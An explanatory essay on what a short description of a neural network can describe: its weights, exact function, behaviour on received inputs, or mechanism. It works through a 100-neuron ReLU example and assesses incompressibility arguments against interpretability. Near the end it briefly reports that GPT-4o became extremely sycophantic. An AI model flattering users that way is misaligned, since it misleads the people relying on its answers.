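# Compressing a neural network's function versus compressing its parameters

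## Four things a description of a network can describe

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total to get its output, which goes to other neurons or out of the network. The architecture specifies how many neurons there are, which ones feed which, and what fixed rule they apply. Training sets the weights, which are also called parameters and here include the biases. A computer starts from random weights, runs the network on example inputs, scores the outputs with a formula (the objective), adjusts every weight a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. The learning rule determines the details of each adjustment. After training, the weights stay fixed. Together,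 the architecture and weights determine the network's output for any input.

The input distribution is the set of inputs a network actually receives, and how often it receives each one. It leaves out most of the inputs the network could accept. For example, a network that sorts photographs will accept any grid of pixel values, and nearly all possible grids look like television static, but people give it photographs.

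Large networks have billions of weights, so people look for shorter descriptions of them. Engineers want smaller files. Researchers who want to understand a network hope that a person could follow a short enough description, though Lillicrap and Kording (2019) were pessimistic about this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. But "a short description of the network" can mean a description of any of four different things: its weights, its exact function, its behaviour on the input distribution, or its mechanism. For the same network, describing the weights can take thousands of bits, while describing the behaviour on the input distribution takes a couple of dozen. A network small enough to work through by hand shows this.

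### A network of 100 neurons

Take a network with one input, x, and 100 neurons that all apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This rule leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) is z if z is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has an input weight w, a bias b and an output weight v, and the network adds up what the neurons produce:

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + … + v₁₀₀·ReLU(w₁₀₀x + b₁₀₀)

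That makes 300 numbers. At 16 bits a number, the file is 4,800 bits long.

The outputs of two of the neurons add up to |x|, the absolute value of x. One neuron has w = 1, b = 0, v = 1, and outputs x when x is positive. The other has w = −1, b = 0, v = 1, and outputs −x when x is negative.

The other 98 neurons have arbitrary weights, except that none of them fires (gives an output above zero) for any x between −1 and 1. This holds when a neuron's bias is negative and at least as large in size as its input weight. For example, take a neuron with input weight w = 2, bias b = −6 and output weight v = 0.5. Since 2x − 6 is negative until x reaches 3, the neuron doesn't fire below that point. Above 3, it adds 1 to the network's output for each further unit of x. Suppose also that the network receives only inputs between −1 and 1.

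### Description length

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a sender who communicates an object to a receiver using a code they agreed on beforehand. The description length is the number of bits in the message, and it depends on what the receiver already knows. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, give the example of two people who both know that grass is green and so need not transmit that fact. Similarly, if the receiver knows Python, the sender can describe the absolute-value function with the three characters "abs", which take 24 bits. If Python had no such function, the sender could write "max(x,-x)", which takes nine characters. In what follows, the receiver knows a general-purpose programming language, the network's architecture, and the range of inputs it meets, but nothing about its weights.

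Kolmogorov complexity is the standard way to make "the shortest description" of an object precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. Ten thousand ones in a row have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A string of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Any program that outputs an object gives an upper bound on its complexity, but no general method computes the exact value. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that ruling out a shorter program would require running all the shorter programs,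 and some of them never halt.

An upper bound on a network's complexity can be far too high. A general-purpose file compressor can't shrink the binary digits of π, yet a short program prints them, so failing to compress something is weak evidence that it is incompressible. Complexity also includes a fixed amount that depends on the language, so Grünwald and Vitányi warn against reading much into the exact complexity of a single object. In the 100-neuron example, a gap of ten or twenty bits is meaningless, but a gap of thousands would remain under any ordinary choice of language. A contrived language could still remove it by having this very network built in.

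A description can also be lossless or lossy. A lossless description lets the receiver rebuild the object exactly, while a lossy one gives the receiver an approximation that differs from the object by no more than a stated tolerance. De Rooij and Vitányi measure how short a lossy description can be by the length of the shortest program that produces an approximation within the tolerance. As the tolerance loosens, this length falls or stays the same.

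However, someone has to choose how to measure the difference, and for a network, the measured quality of a description depends mostly on that choice. Setting all the weights of the 98 silent neurons to zero gives a terrible description of the weights, with 294 of the 300 numbers wrong, but a lossless description of what the network does between −1 and 1. Leaving those neurons alone and raising the bias of the first tidy neuron from 0 to 0.1 keeps 299 numbers right and makes one slightly wrong, but the output is then off by 0.1 for every positive input the network receives.

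### The weights

A description of the weights lets the receiver write down all 300 numbers. A plain list of them takes 4,800 bits. A clever code can reduce this to something over 4,500, because the tidy neurons have simple weights and the restriction on the other 98 rules out about three in four of the possible pairs of w and b, which saves two bits per neuron. If the 98 neurons were drawn at random, then by the counting argument the odds against saving even 20 more bits are over a million to one. 4,800 is close enough to use as a round figure.

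### The exact function

The exact function is the network's output for every possible input, including inputs it never receives. Grünwald and Vitányi extend Kolmogorov complexity to functions by defining a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that can compute the output for any input, to any precision the user requests.

Such a program need not contain the weights, because different weights can give the same function. The neuron with w = 2, b = −6, v = 0.5 computes the same function as one with w = 4, b = −12, v = 0.25. Both are flat up to x = 3, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. In *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models*, Plonka, Riebe and Kolomoitsev (2022) prove that 2n + 2 numbers are enough to fix the function of a network with one input and a single layer of n ReLU neurons. The graph of this function consists of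 straight segments with at most n bends. Each neuron needs two numbers, the position of its bend, −b/w, and the change of slope there, v|w|. The other two numbers describe a straight line to which the neurons' bends are added.

In the example, the description must include the fact that the function is |x| near zero, which takes few bits and determines the straight line. It must also include a bend position and a slope change for each of the other 98 neurons, which makes 196 numbers, or 3,136 bits at 16 bits each. It doesn't need to specify the side on which a neuron fires, because a neuron with its bend to the right of 1 must fire to the right of the bend, and one with its bend to the left of −1 must fire to the left. The order of the neurons doesn't affect their sum, and a code that exploits this saves about another 511 bits.

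The figure of 3,136 assumes 16-bit precision. Dividing one 16-bit number by another usually gives a result with more digits than 16 bits can hold, so describing the results exactly would take more bits, though never many more than describing the weights themselves.

Either way, describing the exact function still takes 3,100 bits, about a third fewer than describing the weights. All of those bits describe what the function does outside the range from −1 to 1, where no input ever falls.

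### The behaviour on the distribution

The behaviour on the distribution is the network's outputs on the inputs it actually receives. A description of this behaviour must match those outputs to within a stated tolerance. In this example the behaviour is |x|, which "abs" describes in 24 bits with zero tolerance.

The length of the description depends on the error tolerance and the input distribution, neither of which is a property of the network. If errors of up to one half are acceptable, the constant ½ is enough for the whole range, and the receiver doesn't need absolute values. If only inputs between 0 and 1 arrive, the behaviour is just x. If inputs up to 10 start to arrive, every neuron with a bend between 1 and 10 becomes part of the behaviour, and the description must include it.

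Silent neurons occur in trained networks. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers and counted two networks as locally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a stated domain. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the domain was every possible image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. They solved an optimisation problem to find the neurons that are always off or always on in this domain, then removed or merged them without changing any output. In MNIST classifiers trained with a mild penalty on large weights, this eliminated about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections. The guarantee is stronger than matching the behaviour, because the domain includes images of random static as well as digits, but weaker than matching the exact function, which also covers brightness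 values outside the domain, such as 7 or −300.

Checking all possible inputs this way is infeasible for a large language model, so people run the model on a lot of text instead. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some layers of a model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. These neurons might be unable to fire at all, or they might respond to patterns so rare that the collection contained none, and the data are not enough to tell which. In practice, then, a claim about behaviour on the distribution is usually a claim about a sample from it, which can miss rare inputs that would make a neuron fire.

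### The mechanism

The mechanism is the series of intermediate steps this particular network takes to get from input to output. In the example, one neuron handles the positive inputs, another handles the negative ones, and the network adds their outputs.

A different program for |x| need not work like this. It could negate x if it is negative, or square x and take the square root. It could also be a network with the same architecture, in which one neuron computes ReLU(1 − x), another contributes 2·ReLU(x), a third ignores its input and always contributes −1, and the rest are set to zero. For x = −0.5 this gives 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, for x = 0.5 it gives 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, and everywhere between −1 and 1 it gives |x|. But it gets there by different steps. For small positive x, one neuron's output falls as x grows while another's rises twice as fast. At x = 2, the new network outputs 3 instead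 of 2.

This is why people care about mechanism even when the behaviour is perfect. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that also uses the two-neuron |x| network, compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different methods. Olah worries that a replacement with the wrong mechanism may behave differently from the original on inputs outside the distribution. The distinction between behaviour and mechanism predates these networks. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture.

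Trained networks differ in this way too. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state) to say whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find where a network kept track of odd and even, they replaced the activity of a few internal units with those units' activity on another sequence, then checked whether the answer switched accordingly. The smallest set that switched the answer at least nine times in ten contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Set size is a crude measure of a mechanism, and it depends on the nine-in-ten threshold. Still, if two networks need different numbers of units to carry the same fact, they are unlikely to work the same way internally.

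Even with complete access to a single network, the usual tests may also fail to single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). It was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations and test each against the criteria researchers normally use. Many passed perfectly. Several different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour with no errors, a given part could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways, and more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states under intervention. A list of what every neuron does would be unambiguous, but about as long as the weights. A much shorter description has to describe the steps more abstractly, and this ambiguity can arise at that level.

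In the 100-neuron network, the abstract description is short and uncontroversial. The sender writes the formula with the two ReLUs and identifies which two of the 100 neurons compute it. Identifying the pair takes about 12 bits, since there are 4,950 possible pairs. The whole message is longer than "abs" but far shorter than a description of the exact function.

### Which descriptions yield which

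A receiver who knows the architecture and gets the weights can run the network on any input, and so has the exact function. A program for the exact function is already a program for the behaviour, since it gives the right output on every input and therefore on the ones that arrive. Writing K for the length of the shortest description, and c for the length of a fixed program that runs a network of this architecture once it has the weights:

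K(behaviour) ≤ K(exact function) ≤ K(weights) + c

Starting with the weights, each object's shortest description is at least about as long as the next object's. In the example, the lengths are 4,800, then about 3,100, then 24.

These inferences don't work in reverse. A receiver who knows only that the network computes |x| between −1 and 1 cannot work out where the 98 bends are, and one who knows only where the bends are cannot work out whether a neuron has w = 2 or w = 4.

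The shortest description of the mechanism also falls between those of the weights and the behaviour in length. The weights determine the mechanism, because running the network shows every intermediate step, and a complete account of the steps gives the outputs on whatever inputs it covers. The mechanism can take more or fewer bits to describe than the exact function. In the example, the mechanism on the inputs that arrive takes far fewer. The order reverses if the 98 silent neurons are replaced with 49 pairs that do fire between −1 and 1, where the two members of a pair share their w and b and have opposite output weights. Each pair cancels at every input, so the exact function is now |x| everywhere and takes 24 bits, while a full account of the steps has to include 49 arbitrary quantities that the network computes and then subtracts from themselves.

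The inequality also means that a lower bound on the description length of a network's behaviour applies to the exact function and, up to the constant, to the weights. If the behaviour takes at least a billion bits to describe, so does the function, and the weights take at least a billion bits minus the constant. But even if the weights take a billion bits, the behaviour might still be describable in three characters.

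## Which of the four the incompressibility argument is about

Anyone who claims that trained networks are hard to compress therefore has to specify what they would be compressing. Lillicrap and Kording made such a claim in a 2019 paper addressed to neuroscientists. Researchers can read every weight of an artificial network and run any experiment on it, yet nobody, they write, can say how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. The code that trains the network, however, is less than 100 lines long, and students learn to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and advise neuroscientists to study how a brain develops and learns before working out what its individual connections do.

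Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A person can understand a system in a meaningful way only through a compact description of it.
2. A system that recognises objects or plays Go as well as people do must contain a lot of information about objects or Go.
3. Most of that information can't be compressed.
4. So no compact description of the system will work as well as the system itself.
5. The recipe (the architecture, objective and learning rule) does have a compact description, so that is where to look for understanding.

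Their conclusion is tentative. They recommend the recipe "at least for the moment", and allow that someone may find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly. Their test for such a language is whether a programmer could use it to write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training anything. They don't claim to have a proof that no such description exists, but suggest looking for one.

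### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Three rules are enough for a player never to lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Lillicrap and Kording contrast this with Go. Writers have long tried to reduce Go to books of advice, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording infer that the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that however many you write down, the missing ones would still improve play a lot.

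The three rules for tic-tac-toe describe how to play well. They don't describe any particular player, and two players who never lose may still choose different moves. This is an even looser target than the behaviour of one network, because the description only has to yield some system that scores as well. Any description of a network's behaviour does that, so the new target goes at the short end of the earlier inequality:

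K(some system that performs as well) ≤ K(behaviour) ≤ K(exact function) ≤ K(weights) + c

This makes the argument powerful if it works. If everything that plays Go well needs a long description, then so does everything to the right of it in the inequality, and so does any account of a Go network's mechanism that is complete enough to run. But the evidence then has to be about good play, and the number of weights in a particular trained network is weak evidence because the network might have more weights than it needs.

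Part of their evidence is the number of possible games of Go. They put it above 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸, or around 10¹⁶⁰⁰ for reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. However, a game can have a vast number of possible courses and a very short winning strategy. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With a hundred heaps of a thousand objects each, the number of possible games is astronomical. Yet a player can win from any winnable position by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of ones in each column.

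Perfect play in Go also has a short description if time doesn't matter. A program of a few pages at most could contain the rules, follow every possible continuation to its end, and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. If the rules forbid repeating a position, the program would eventually finish, though no real computer could run it for long enough. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure good play in Go is highly compressible. Lillicrap and Kording avoid this problem by claiming only that nobody knows a compact way to express the "instantaneous valuation" of a position. No known description of good play is both short and fast to run.

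Their balloon example, by contrast, involves facts that no amount of computing would recover from a few principles. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. A person has to learn these facts by seeing balloons or hearing about them. Lillicrap and Kording think that much of the world consists of such peculiarities, and that most of the information in a working model comes from the world. This is much better support for the claim that the information doesn't compress, and it applies to recognising photographs and using language, where doing well requires knowing many arbitrary facts.

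It is unclear how many bits these facts add up to. The paper cites estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and over a megabyte of information about their own language. It also says that people know more than a few bytes, and possibly megabytes, about each category. At three bytes per category, that makes 90 kilobytes, and at a megabyte per category, 30 gigabytes. Multiplying overstates the total, since categories overlap and most of what is true of spaniels is also true of terriers. For comparison, 8 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes. The low estimate, with language included, would fit into that space around ten thousand times, while the high estimate wouldn't fit.

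Even the low estimate would fill a book of several hundred pages, which is too long for the compact description they have in mind. So the argument holds even if the number is very uncertain. But an estimate that ranges from a megabyte to tens of gigabytes is of very little use to someone who wants to know how much smaller a network could be without behaving differently.

Their one figure for networks comes from ImageNet, a benchmark that requires sorting photographs into categories. They report that networks trained on it "cannot readily be compressed" below about 100,000 free parameters. This was roughly the smallest size researchers had reached by then, so it doesn't rule out a smaller network that does as well. Even if it were a true minimum, it would undercut their abstract, which describes a network's knowledge as contained in millions of weights, because the behaviour wouldn't need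 most of them. They add that people can't understand the compressed networks either, so making a network smaller doesn't necessarily make it easier to follow.

### The argument applied to each description

If the argument is about the weights, as the abstract suggests, its conclusion may well be true of many networks. Some of the randomness of the starting weights may survive training, as in the 98 silent neurons. But that randomness has nothing to do with balloons or Go. If it were the reason the weights don't compress, a short description might still cover everything the network does.

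The incompressibility argument applies to the exact function only through the inequality, because Lillicrap and Kording base none of their premises on inputs that a network never receives.

Of the four, behaviour on the distribution fits their examples best. Here the conclusion depends on how much error is allowed. They say that more compressed approximations tend to perform poorly in complex domains, and so don't get around the problem. But they accept that lossy models can be useful, and mention one that predicts eye movements well enough for some practical purpose. They deny that a compact description could match the network's performance, but a less accurate description could still be short, like the constant ½ as an approximation of |x|.

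Their opening complaint, that nobody can say how a network recognises a cat, is about mechanism. They return to mechanism when they discuss the common hope among neuroscientists that brains have a mid-level description comparable to the temperature and pressure of a gas. They reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and retain traces of their past only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. They conclude that a compact mid-level model can't work in domains where the environment has no compact description.

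This conclusion covers models that have to produce the right outputs by themselves, but not a description of the network's steps that omits the stored facts. For example, it takes two sentences to explain how to find a number in a phone book, and someone who has heard them understands how the book works without knowing any of the numbers. Similarly, if a network has a general procedure for retrieving facts about objects, a short description of this procedure could be correct even though the facts don't compress. Trained networks might not separate procedures from facts so neatly, but the argument gives no reason to think they can't.

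In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want more from an explanation. They want a causal explanation of a network's internals to be detailed enough to run as a program, and they call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's. By this standard, a complete explanation of the phone book has to include the phone numbers, and the incompressibility argument applies in full. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more detail than someone who wants to monitor or steer a model.

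### The recipe and the data

The recipe is short, but it can produce very different networks depending on the training data. If you use the same code to train one network on photographs of animals and another on X-rays, they will have different weights and behave differently. Without the data, then, the recipe determines none of the four things a description of a network can specify.

Lillicrap and Kording write that the vast majority of the incompressible parameters come from the data, and their diagram of what a theory of the brain should contain lists compact principles and incompressible data separately. They also think no one can communicate the data in any straightforward sense, because a person who heard the contents and label of every image read out wouldn't meaningfully understand the whole.

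To specify one particular network, a sender has to add the training data and the random seed, a number from which the computer generates the starting weights and the order of the examples. An exact copy also requires the same software and the same rounding of numbers. All this together is a complete description of the weights, but a very long one. Take, for illustration, a language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 130,000. It takes 17 bits to pick out one token from that many. The comparison is then:

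- weights: 8 billion × 16 bits = 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes
- data: 15 trillion × 17 bits = 255 trillion bits, or about 32 terabytes

The raw data are about 2,000 times as long as the weights. Even if the text compressed to a tenth of its size, it would still be 200 times as long, so sending the recipe and the data would take far more bits than sending the weights. It makes more sense to think of the weights as helping to compress the data. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains that what a model can predict needn't be stored separately, so a receiver with the trained model could store the text in fewer bits.

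The result changes if the receiver already has the data, because the sender then only has to supply the code, the name of the dataset and the seed, which might take a few thousand bytes. This is a legitimate description length, but no human is a receiver of this kind. Reading 15 trillion tokens at five tokens a second, day and night, would take about 95,000 years.

Go is again a special case, because AlphaGo Zero, the program DeepMind presented in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its training data therefore follow from the rules of Go, the code and the random seed. In principle, a modest amount of code determines every weight, so the weights, the exact function, the behaviour and the mechanism all have short descriptions. None of these descriptions shows how the program chooses a move, because the only way to use them is to repeat the training.

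Such cases also occur outside machine learning. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) describes Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that some processes follow simple laws, yet the only way to learn their outcome is to simulate them. If training is like this, a person can understand the training recipe perfectly and still have no idea what the resulting network will do in a particular case.

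The recipe is still worth knowing. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who knows it can change it and build networks for other tasks, while someone who has a network's weights but no idea how training works can do little beyond the task the network already performs. For brains, they put the inherited equivalent of the recipe at no more than 6 billion bits, the length of the human genome, and expect the relevant part to be much smaller. But a recipe describes a whole family of networks. If two networks share a recipe and only one of them misreads a certain road sign, you can't tell which one from the recipe alone.

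### Whether understanding needs a compact description

The argument also assumes that understanding requires compactness. Lillicrap and Kording support this assumption by describing how things feel to people who work in machine learning, and they limit it to what has been true "so far". They add that humans or other intelligent beings may find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description.

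In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld defends the stronger claim that understanding consists in compressing information so that it is mentally useful. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers a few essential points and some general methods, and can rebuild the proof from them. By his definition, one person understands a thing better than another in a given context to the extent that they can generate more of the information useful in that context from a shorter accurate description.

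Under this definition, one person can understand more than another, and a description doesn't have to meet a threshold to count. A six-year-old who knows that her father is late because his meeting ran long understands a little, and her mother, who has sat through such meetings, understands more. Similarly, a description that captures a tenth of what a network does may improve someone's understanding even if the rest can never be compressed. The definition also makes the choice of object depend on the context. Predicting a network's answers requires information about its behaviour, while editing the network requires information about its weights or mechanism.

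Queloz and Beckmann argue that compression is a by-product of understanding, not the same thing. In their view, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts relate. The model makes predictions possible, and those predictions make compression possible. Their example is Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of observations into three laws, which also predict where Venus will be next year. A stenographer could have shortened the same catalogue by abbreviating common words, but the abbreviations would not have helped predict Venus's position.

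They split a description into two parts and add up the lengths:

L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of whatever the model leaves unpredicted in the data. Kepler's laws make both short. A large neural network predicts well but uses an enormous number of weights, so L(D|M) is short and L(M) is very long. Queloz and Beckmann call this "opaque understanding". They expect it wherever predictive accuracy matters most, because there is then no pressure for the model to be simple enough to explain.

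People face other pressures, in their view. We have limited memories, and we need to show others what we know and teach it to them. These pressures favor a few principles that can be explained in a conversation. However, a chess grandmaster can have a good model of the game without being able to put it into words. If so, someone can understand a system without having a compact description of it, and the first step of the argument is too strong. It is more plausible as a claim about understanding that one researcher can pass on to another.

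The shortest description also isn't always the easiest to use. Queloz and Beckmann give an example from logic, where a single connective, "not both" (written A↑B), can replace "and", "or", "not" and all the others. But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Although the reduction is a real discovery about logic, longer statements quickly become unreadable, so the notation is a bad one for reasoning about other subjects.

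### A ZIP file of the weights

The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* credits jake_mendel with the objection that compressing a network is not enough to understand it. According to the post, ZIP probably shrinks a network's weights more than any interpretability technique does, but nobody would say that they had interpreted a network by zipping it.

One commenter suspects that the savings arise because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the standard number formats are inefficient for numbers distributed like that. A simple check is to zip an equally large file of random bell-curve numbers. If it shrinks as much as the real weights do, the savings come from how computers store numbers and not from anything the network learned.

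This fits Queloz and Beckmann's reply to a similar objection about text. They say that ZIP does exploit structure, because it finds repeated strings and common symbols, but that what matters is what the structure belongs to. The stenographer found patterns in the catalogue's notation, while Kepler found patterns in the motion of planets. Wilkenfeld answers instead that his account is about what people can use to reconstruct information, and he thinks people could hardly ever encode a proof by the patterns of symbols a computer might exploit.

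The post proposes that understanding needs compression and local decodability, which means that you can answer a question about one part of the original by reading a small part of the compressed version. Someone who understands a system can usually answer such a question without going through everything they know, but a computer generally can't read one number in the middle of a ZIP file without unpacking what comes before it.

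Local decoding is too weak as an extra requirement. A commenter notes that the compression method behind ZIP can easily be modified to allow it. For example, if you cut the weights into blocks of a thousand and compressed each block separately, you could look up any weight by unpacking one block. The file would be somewhat larger, and you would understand the network no better than before. The post also warns that locally decodable codes become exponentially long if only two bits can be read per question. But those codes have to work even when some of the bits are corrupted, which is more than an explanation needs.

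Another commenter asks why the parts of an explanation should correspond to parts of the file. In this commenter's view, a good description has parts that fit together in simple ways, so you can think about one without unpacking the rest. In the short account of the 100-neuron network's mechanism, for example, you can check the part about the neuron for positive inputs without knowing anything about the one for negative inputs. You can also cut a ZIP file into blocks, but knowing what is in each block doesn't tell you how the blocks work together.

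Another reply is that ZIP compresses weights as a list of numbers, without using what the network does with them. One commenter gives the example of four weights, 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785, arranged in a two-by-two grid. At 32 bits each, they take 128 bits. But multiplying a point's coordinates by this grid rotates the point by 54 degrees (the comment says 36, but 0.587785 is the cosine of 54). If the receiver knows that the grid is a rotation by a whole number of degrees, nine bits are enough to specify the angle, which also describes what the weights do.

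One can also compress the network's behaviour instead of its weights, and another commenter considers behaviour to be what matters for AI safety. They note that someone could compress a network at several levels, including the training setup, and that these levels differ in how quickly they yield the information you want. The training recipe and data determine the behaviour, but deriving the behaviour from them takes a lot of work.

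However, a short description of behaviour gives no information about mechanism, and requiring the right mechanism doesn't rule out the ZIP file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as faithful if its intermediate values match the network's. An unzipped copy of the weights reproduces those values exactly, so it would be perfectly faithful. They exclude ZIP files by saying that explanations are compressions that facilitate understanding. That sounds right, but it doesn't explain what makes a compression understandable. A description can evidently be short and completely faithful to the mechanism but useless to a human reader.

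### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give a later version of the argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They write that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while a person can only work with a very short explanation. They find it unlikely that anyone could reduce a model's behaviour to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They add that doing so might suggest that the model itself could be far simpler and more efficient.

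Like the 2019 paper, this argument moves from the size of the weights to the length of a description of behaviour, but the file size is only an upper bound on that length. A short description would not necessarily lead to a more efficient model either, since the short program for perfect Go is hopelessly slow. The range of possible lengths is also huge, as a terabyte is a billion times as long as a kilobyte. For a terabyte of weights, a description a million times shorter would be a megabyte long, about the size of a thick book. A team of researchers could work with a book, even if none of them could keep it all in mind.

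Their point about edge cases is stronger. They accept that one can compress a model a lot by identifying its core features, but they think this loses the rare cases where simple rules give the wrong answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with such cases, which form a heavy tail like the one in Go and are often where the risks are. This argument is about behaviour, and it shows that a tolerance for average error can be misleading. A description that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong in every case that a safety engineer is worried about.

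Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. They favor representation engineering, a method of finding meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to change what a model does. Lillicrap and Kording reject this kind of analogy for brains, because the parts of a brain aren't interchangeable like the atoms of a gas. If the same is true of artificial networks, a high-level description will lose rare cases, so the argument from edge cases counts against it as much as against a short account of the mechanism. The description may still be good enough to steer a model.

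Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the general claim that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use, though he doesn't name Hendrycks and Hiscott. He observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This isn't a convincing reply to the argument about length, because Lillicrap and Kording already grant that researchers have complete access to a network, and being able to inspect every weight doesn't shorten the description.

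Potts is more convincing when he lists partial explanations that turned out to be useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing a network's outputs back to their causes, and used it to find an image classifier that was then the best on ImageNet. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern in the text, led to better designs for another type of network. Neither case required a compact description of a whole network, and both count against the 2019 paper's claim that such methods are far from helping anyone improve a network's performance. Potts says he still has no success story to point to in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed this from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its weights or circuits helped to find or fix the problem.

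## How much of the weights the behaviour needs

How far a trained network can be compressed depends on what has to stay the same. The saving can be as small as 0.1% if every possible input must still produce the same output, but it can exceed 95% if the network only has to keep doing well on a test.

### The same function on every input

Describing only the exact function of the 100-neuron network saved about a third of the bits, because one of each neuron's three numbers only set a scale. In a wider network, each neuron has many more numbers, so this saving almost disappears.

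As in the 100-neuron network, the function never changes if you reorder the neurons of a layer, or if you multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number.

A typical layer in a small language model has 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs. Leaving out the biases, it has 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 4.7 million, which take 75.5 million bits at 16 bits each. A sender who doesn't have to preserve the order of the neurons saves log₂(3,072!) bits, which is about 31,000, or 0.04% of the total. Rescaling lets the sender set one input weight of every neuron to 1 or −1, which saves at most 15 bits per neuron, or 46,000 bits. Together, the two savings are about 0.1% of the total.

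A network could have more freedom of this kind. For example, the pairs of neurons that cancel each other out can have any weights, provided they still cancel. In networks with one hidden layer, though, this extra freedom arises only by coincidence. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites a proof by Petzka and colleagues that reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function if the weights are generic, meaning roughly that no neurons line up or cancel exactly. Weights drawn at random are generic with probability 1.

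*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to work out the weights of deeper networks from their outputs alone. (Körding also co-wrote the incompressibility argument.) If a network has two inputs, its graph is a surface made of flat pieces that meet along folds, and each fold marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. The fold of a first-layer neuron is a straight line, whose equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. The fold of a neuron in the next layer bends wherever it crosses the fold of a first-layer neuron, because the first-layer neuron starts or stops contributing there. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons.

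Their algorithm finds the folds by querying the network along many lines and looking for sudden changes in slope. They tested it on small networks, some trained on handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors.

The method requires the folds of every two connected neurons to cross somewhere. If neuron B is off whenever neuron A is on, the weight from A to B never affects the output, so no amount of querying will reveal it. Rolnick and Körding note that random weights have a probability above zero of producing such a network.

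Phuong and Lampert (2020) prove a related theorem in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* for architectures with a single output whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they construct one network whose function fixes its weights up to reordering and rescaling, when compared with almost any other network of the same architecture. They don't prove that a typical network has this property, and their theorem doesn't cover the layer above, which widens from 768 to 3,072. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct deep networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers, taken alone, is fixed by its function, but the whole network isn't.

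*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) defines a network's *functional dimension* as the number of independent ways in which tiny changes to the weights can change its function. The number of weights minus the functional dimension is the number of independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. For the 768-to-3,072-to-768 layer with generic weights, this difference is 3,072, one for each neuron's scale. In deeper networks, the functional dimension can differ between two sets of weights for the same architecture.

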